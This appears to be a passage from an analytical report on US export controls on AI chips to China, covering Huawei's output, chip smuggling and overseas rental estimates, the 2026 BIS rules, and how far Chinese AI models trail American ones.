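Together these chips supply 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will make about 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, it is no more than 6 percent.

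Epoch also estimated that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The forecast assumes that CXMT raises its HBM production from 30,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM at first and 65 percent by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that Nvidia buys about half of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027 and 2028.

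The 1 percent figure leaves out chips that don't use HBM. One of them, the 950PR, provides more than 40 percent of Huawei's compute in 2026, equal to about 1.6 percent of Nvidia's output, and its memory may well be Chinese. If Huawei kept making such chips, it could exceed the forecast without any foreign memory. Its published plans through 2029 include no more of them, but a severe shortage could change those plans.

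More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up, because its chips are also weaker. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese memory. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would leave a total gap of about 100 times.

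Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. This year it plans to ship systems that link 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But data in the larger system has to pass through shared connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well the system works. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

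A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. His claim is inconsistent with Epoch's figures on chip quantity and speed. The figures are less conclusive about inference, which often depends on memory speed. Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth in 2028, three times the equivalent percentage for arithmetic.

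### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 percent of the computing power at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

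The power estimate began with satellite images. AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so the cooling equipment on a roof shows which buildings probably contain them and how much power those buildings can use. Four buildings had dense cooling, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that three of the four were running. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks on the estimate: a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators.

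The images can't show which chips are in the buildings, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

In August 2024 the world's largest AI data centre, a Google site, had about 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's Horinger campus in China reached that size two years later. By then the world's largest site had 14 times as much computing power as the 2024 leader, with the maximum doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed it, so Horinger is fairly representative of China's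 largest data centres.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China has over 40 percent as much data-centre power as the United States but, on Epoch's figures, only about a seventh as much AI compute, so electricity does not explain the difference. Less efficient chips account for part of it. Xataka reports that a Chinese site with the same power as a leading American one would have only 40 percent of the American site's compute.

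### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

Critics of the controls argue that they backfire by helping Huawei. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier, whose growing revenue pays for better chips. In mid-2025, after the US government had blocked the H20, Nvidia sold none in China for a whole quarter. Epoch AI reports that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least on paper.

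The Chinese government has added to this demand. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. It also quotes Jensen Huang saying in May 2026 that Nvidia had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market.

Forced demand could also improve Huawei's software, because developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults that Huawei can fix. Some of this is happening. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cautions that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei did not specify which ones used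 its chips. The first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words, needs far more compute than the later ones.

Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for it in 2014. This weakens the claim that the controls caused China's effort to build the industry, but they could still have sped it up by making foreign supplies unreliable.

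The better reply from supporters of the controls is that supply, rather than demand, limits Huawei. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes and can't get enough memory to make more, losing Nvidia as a competitor does not raise its output this year. The extra profit may help later, but the controls on chipmaking tools and memory restrict what Huawei can buy with it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. It also calculates that three million imported H200s would give China more compute than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

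Critics and defenders of the controls are partly discussing different rules. Restricting chip sales to China sends customers to Huawei, but the limits on chipmaking tools and memory keep Huawei from making enough chips for all of them. A government could allow chip sales and still restrict tools and memory, which is roughly what the Trump administration tried when it allowed H200 sales.

There is better evidence that the controls have changed the direction of Chinese research. Huawei plans to stack logic dies to get around SMIC's limits, and most of the machines that bond the layers are not under American control. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type of these machines, made 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But Huawei doesn't plan to use stacked logic in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Epoch expects Nvidia to do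 so in 2028 with denser dies.

The effect of the controls will be easier to judge once the stockpile of foreign memory runs out. If Huawei's output stalls in 2027, supply was the limit and the controls on tools and memory are working. If CXMT produces much more HBM than analysts forecast, that will strengthen the argument that the controls push China toward self-reliance, especially if investment grew faster in restricted products than in similar products that foreigners still sold freely. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would also have let analysts see whether Chinese companies cancelled Ascend orders, but Beijing limited imports.

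### One laboratory or the whole country

A national total can mislead, because a developer can train a model only on the chips it can gather. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. About 1,900 chips could do that in 60 days, which is less than a thousandth of the H100e in ChinaTalk's April estimate. Even if DeepSeek left out some of the compute it used, as Corvino suspects, a company could train such a model in a country with very few advanced chips.

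This is a good argument against relying on the seven-to-one ratio, but it proves less about the frontier today. V3 dates from 2024, and the largest data centres have grown more than tenfold since. Developers also need chips for experiments that fail and for serving customers. If one company gathers enough chips for a huge training run, others have to go without unless the national supply grows.

Chinese-made chips would be hard to gather on that scale. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026 combined. TechNode (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia. Those chips are half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make this year, but they would supply only about as much compute as Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends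 to use them for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them.

Rented chips are easier to bring together because they are already in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. They therefore make up a larger share of the compute that Chinese developers can use for their most advanced models (about a third, by ChinaTalk's November estimate) than of China's total compute.

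## Smuggled chips and rented computing abroad

The two main ways for Chinese companies to get around the limits on chip sales are to buy chips smuggled into China and to rent chips in data centres abroad. Smuggling breaks American export law, but renting was largely legal until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for all but small amounts of it.

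### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smugglers don't publish sales figures, so analysts rely on the cases that journalists and prosecutors uncover. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of that total, one based on diversion, when chips leave the legitimate supply chain outside China, and the other on resale to buyers inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

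For its diversion estimate, Epoch listed 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. The smallest case is that of a college student with six A100s. The two largest, concerning Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on two allegations that were unproven when Epoch published it.

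Investigators miss some smuggling, so Epoch estimates the total by dividing the alleged amount by the share it thinks they detect. The estimate depends heavily on that share.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.8 million |
| 25 percent | 1.1 million |
| 80 percent | 350,000 |

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling investigators detect. Epoch uses a median estimate of 25 percent, partly because investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It expects them to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender also exposes that smuggler's earlier shipments.

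The table assumes that every alleged chip reached China, but Epoch discounts the doubtful ones. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro chips, between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, and takes off about another 20 percent for inaccurate reports. A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range:

- Supermicro's 141,000 H100e becomes about 106,000, and Megaspeed's 111,000 becomes about 55,000. With 30,000 from the other cases, that makes 191,000.
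- Taking off 20 percent leaves 153,000.
- Dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent gives about 610,000.

Epoch's own simulation, which draws each input at random many times, has a median of 530,000.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal in China, so reporters can find dealers and ask about their business. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 dealers and the New York Times nearly 100. Sales per dealer are much less certain. Epoch uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and more for the months of 2025 when the United States blocked the H20. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

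Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which produces a narrower range than either estimate. The narrower range is reasonable only if the estimates' errors are independent. But five cases appear in both lists of evidence, and both lists rely on press reports, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch's. ChinaTalk's count of 452,000 H100e through 2025 started from an estimate for 2024 by Grunewald and Fist at CNAS, a think tank. Epoch estimates about 23 percent more chips than the two sources combined, but 47 percent more computing power than ChinaTalk, because it assumes that smugglers carried newer models. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 has more than twice the processing power of an H100. The overlap between the estimates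 is not independent confirmation, because Epoch also modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS work.

The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records of their server trade provides a more independent check on Epoch's total. In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, an H100e cost roughly $15,000 to $18,000. If the servers behind the gap contained similar chips at similar prices, they held about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. That is a plausible share of Epoch's total for one route, although two customs services can also record the same lawful shipment differently.

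### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department has indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. It accuses the employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, called "Company-1" in the indictment. Epoch AI reports that, according to prosecutors, Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers, and brokers moved most of them to China. But prosecutors explicitly say only that $510 million worth, a fifth of the total, reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch counts at least half of the total as having reached China.

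The charges became public long after BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1. Other investigations may be under way without public charges, which is one reason to think the public cases understate the extent of smuggling.

An indictment is only an accusation, but Epoch's list includes a much smaller case with stronger evidence. In that case, Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, less than 1 percent of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the 12 cases combined.

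The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Smuggling would explain the difference of about 50,000, but the missing chips might instead have been in storage or at sites that the catalogue left out.

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that its assets rose roughly 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion. This growth gave investigators a reason to look at Megaspeed, but it doesn't show where the company's chips went.

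The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes its timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments dated 16 November 2026. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed. According to the statement, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six separate investigations into chip smuggling.

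Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. Authorities suspected that Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang, had given inaccurate information about her role, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime. Megaspeed says it obeys American export law. The Associated Press reports that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Publishing that census in a form outsiders could check would settle much of the matter.

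The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. The US attorney general said his department had reached no conclusion, and Beijing called the accusation groundless. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. None of this is evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips.

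On the same day, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List. These were its first additions in 13 months, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

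Experts disagree about how much the listing restricts Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argues that it has almost no effect on the company's access to Nvidia chips. BIS left out a designation that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, from Tom's Hardware, counters that a separate rule already brings advanced chips under American law wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware has the better argument on advanced chips, since Megaspeed now needs a licence that BIS will deny by default. But the listing came 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to the company.

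### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that rents chips never takes possession of them, so it doesn't need smugglers or front companies. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several such deals. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200 chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

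Known rental deals account for only a small part of the estimated total. Tencent's 15,000 chips provide about 34,000 H100e, and about 35 deals of that size would be needed to reach ChinaTalk's November estimate of 1.2 million H100e. That estimate is nearly twice Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025, so renting probably supplies more computing than smuggling does.

Tan cites the small size of some rentals as a reason to doubt controls, because INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but are far too few to train a new one. This is true of the largest models today. But if the chips were B200s, and a developer used them as efficiently as DeepSeek used its own, they could have supplied in about three weeks all the compute that DeepSeek reported for training V3.

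Supporters of controls on renting think it makes no sense to forbid selling a chip to a Chinese company while allowing the company to use the same chip over the internet. Renting a chip is equivalent to owning it for most purposes, although a weapon that must work without a connection needs its own chips.

Opponents point out that the United States has more power over a rented chip than over one in China, because a cloud company can cut off a customer, while a smuggled chip keeps working until it breaks. American law also lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, which could show what Chinese developers are doing. Some foreign data centres might buy Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, though Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have few to export.

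The opponents' argument is strongest if Washington would cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres in time. Tan says it could do this only once, because the companies would then stop relying on those data centres. But if Washington waits for the most damaging moment, developers can train models in the meantime, and it can't take those models back.

### Identifying chips from a model's weights

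A trained model can contain evidence of which chips its developer used. Developers set a model's weights to random numbers before training, and some of those weights barely change during training. The random numbers can depend on the design of the chip that generated them, so the nearly unchanged weights can reveal the type of chip. In a November 2026 report, Unemployment Labs checked this method on 24 validation models and matched six models to Blackwell chips, which the US government has not approved for sale to China.

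Such a match doesn't show where the chips were. A B200 would leave the same pattern in Shanghai as in Malaysia, and a Chinese developer who rented one in Malaysia before November 2026 probably broke no law. The pattern also identifies only the chip that generated the initial weights, and the developer could have done most of the training on other chips. The method is still useful because it doesn't rely on what a developer admits, but it works only when outsiders can examine the weights.

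### The May and November 2026 measures

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt first with Chinese companies that own chips abroad. Its 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips to them, and the AI Diffusion Rule later moved this requirement into a new section of the regulations. After BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS dated 31 May, confirmed that it did.

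The guidance did not mention renting. It also allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. A Malaysian company could therefore still buy chips and rent them to a Chinese customer, as long as the chips did not count as "for" a Chinese company under the 2023 rule.

The rule that took effect on 19 November directly covers renting. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed this limit. At the prices in Epoch's smuggling cases, that is about $12 million worth of chips. INF Tech's rental would be about seven times the limit and Tencent's about 45 times.

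The limit applies to the total that a data centre provides to all such companies. BIS adds together data centres that share workloads, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing work among several sites. To keep 1.2 million H100e while staying under the limit, Chinese companies would need about 1,600 data centres that shared no workloads, and they could not train a single large model across them.

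Enforcement relies mainly on customer checks. A chip seller has to find out who a data centre's customers are and whether restricted companies own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers who use rented chips to train or supply models for restricted companies, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by hiring a foreign company to do the training.

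Data centre operators have duties even if they had no part in importing the chips. Those already providing significant computing power to restricted companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. This could affect many contracts, including those that run for five to seven years. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* cites a New York Times report on a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 and expected to serve a large Chinese technology company. The centre will hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, far above the new limit.

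Chinese customers could keep their access under the licence requirement, because BIS will review these applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. If it approves most of them, Washington will learn who the customers are, but they will still have their computing power.

BIS also exempted recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users. A data centre may provide unlimited computing power for them if the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale explains that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content, so an operator has to know what its customer is running. Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, though they have the technical ability.

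### Five countries and the risk of smuggling

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a local competitor can't. Exports to the United Arab Emirates face a similar requirement, with an exemption for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

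These licences address smuggling more directly than the customer checks, because BIS can examine a buyer before the chips leave. But they cover only the countries on the list, and smugglers can move elsewhere. BIS says it may add more countries. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS may also respond to governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. It also reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

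### Whether BIS had the power to do this

The legal basis for the rental controls is uncertain because BIS had earlier advised that cloud computing fell outside its rules. The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips. If a data centre starts using its chips for a restricted customer above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips, which needs a licence.

BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would define remote access as an export. WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law to control remote access. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which has not become law. A company that lost a large contract could ask a court whether BIS acted beyond its powers.

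BIS also claims that some renting was already illegal under the 2023 requirement. It interprets the requirement as applying when a Chinese company was the exclusive or main user of a data centre, meaning that it had more than half of the computing power. BIS has told companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. The claim is also hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice.

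The bill would go further than the November rule by also covering data centres inside the United States, where the rule doesn't apply because the chips have never been exported. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. American agencies could monitor those companies more easily there, but the companies would still get the compute.

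### Checking where a chip is

Export rules depend on records of where chips went, and smugglers falsify records. Location verification would instead measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known site. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

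If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slower reply proves much less, because a poor connection also causes delays.

The method works only while the chip is online and its key is secure. If smugglers disconnect a chip, inspectors can tell from the missing reply that something may be wrong, but not where the chip is. They could still rule out the chips that replied and look for the rest. In the Megaspeed case, this could have shown within days how many of the 50,000 missing chips were still in Southeast Asia. The method would not help BIS control renting, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

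## Whether less computing power has meant weaker Chinese models

Most measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. That is less than China's shortage of compute would suggest, and it is hard to tell how much of the gap the export controls caused.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, regularly evaluates Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones. That November it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Beijing company Moonshot and the best Chinese model at the time, also lagged behind them.

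CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged American models by about eight months. It used benchmark results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The difference between the two determines a model's chance of solving a task. V4's ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5, the best American model tested, would succeed more than 92 percent of the time.

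Epoch AI found a smaller gap of four months between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than that of the earlier best model. Comparing open and closed models here is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 led the open models and also outscored Alibaba's closed ones.

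The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched models four months older on short hacking tasks. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

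Later measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on questions about furniture-assembly photographs and six to seven months on cyber tasks. In late November, Tom's Hardware projected in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap could reach nine months.

| Source | Date (2026) | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 |
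| Epoch AI | May | Best open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI | September | Open and closed models, visual reasoning | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

### Why the measurements disagree

How far behind Chinese models appear depends most on the choice of benchmark. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 model looked about two months behind, according to CAISI, which had committed to its own tests before seeing any results. V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics contest, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5, but a test can't show much difference between models that both score near the maximum. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78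 percent.

Developers can also tune their models to published tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months would give CAISI's estimate of eight, although most of CAISI's benchmarks are public too.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, when it came out, matched an American model only 3.4 months older. If Z.ai had then released nothing for three months, the gap would have grown to more than six months. Epoch's daily average includes these waits between releases, which a release-day comparison leaves out.

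Rankings and percentages are even less stable. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models were six to eight months behind. K3 ranked third in the world on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, but The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it was ninth by September.

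K3 was also much weaker at hacking than its ranking suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap between Chinese and American models' scores, as measured by Bloomberg Intelligence, fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Yet in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28 percent below the best American model's 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Anthropic had released a stronger model. A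 percentage gap depends on how the index spaces its scores, so it can't be converted into a lag in months.

Cost comparisons depend on which American model is used. AISI found that V4 cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved. But Opus 4.5 was expensive when it was new, and by 2026 American companies sold models of similar ability for less. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with a similar overall score, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

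Judged by real use, Chinese models improved more between 2025 and 2026 than the lag in months suggests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### What the compute gap would predict

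A simple model shows how long a lag to expect from less training compute. Suppose that the leader's training compute grows *g*-fold each year and the follower always has *k* times less. The follower then reaches the leader's current level once the leader's compute would have grown *k*-fold:

lag in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

Better algorithms also let developers get the same result from less compute. If these gains multiply the value of compute by *a* each year on both sides, the level that the follower has to reach comes sooner:

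lag in years = ln *k* / ln (*ga*)

The table uses illustrative values of *g* = 5 and *a* = 3. The value of *g* is slightly higher than the fourfold yearly growth implied by the doubling every six months since about 2010.

| Follower's disadvantage (*k*) | Lag without efficiency gains | Lag with efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 7 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
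| 30 | 25 months | 15 months |

The model predicts that a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would produce a lag of 10 months even with efficiency gains, longer than any gap measured in 2026. By the same model, a lag of four to eight months implies a disadvantage of only about 2.5 to six times.

Epoch's estimates of training compute suggest that the real disadvantage was larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used about one-eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, from August 2025, and scored almost as high on Epoch's index. At *a* = 3, less than six months of efficiency gains would account for a factor of 1.7, leaving a factor of nearly seven unexplained. Some of that remaining gap may be estimation error, because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

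Compute is also a poor guide to quality among American models. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scored lower.

The formula counts the compute for one training run but leaves out the experiments beforehand. It assumes that both sides use compute equally well and that the follower learns nothing from the leader's models. It also assumes that developers release models as soon as they are ready, but Epoch notes that leading American companies sometimes hold back their best ones. These delays make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

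It also holds *k* constant. If American training compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese training compute only threefold, the lag would grow by about 2.3 months each year, so controls can have little visible effect at first and a larger one later.

### More efficient training

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of efficiency. It uses a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only the parts of the model needed for each piece of text. DeepSeek also used less precise arithmetic and reduced the data that chips had to store and exchange, which suited the H800, a chip with deliberately slow links to other chips.

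Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026) explains that DeepSeek calculated V3's $5.576 million cost by multiplying the chip-hours of its main training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is not what DeepSeek paid, and it leaves out the rest of its research and development. It is a reasonable measure of one run's compute, but repeating DeepSeek's work from scratch would have taken far more money.

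American developers can train efficiently too. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, used slightly more compute than DeepSeek's R1 update from about two months earlier and scored about the same. DeepSeek also published its methods, so its rivals could adopt them. In the formula, a twofold efficiency advantage would cut the follower's lag from 10 months to seven if only the follower had it, but the advantage disappears once the leader copies the methods.

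### Distillation of American models

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training on stronger models' answers. The method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it in training as often as it likes, according to a former Alibaba engineer whom NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* cites from a Reuters investigation.

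Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

China's armed forces also use the technique. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a paper by a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that they could run the model inside military networks. Work on this scale needs few chips, so limits on chip exports would hardly affect it.

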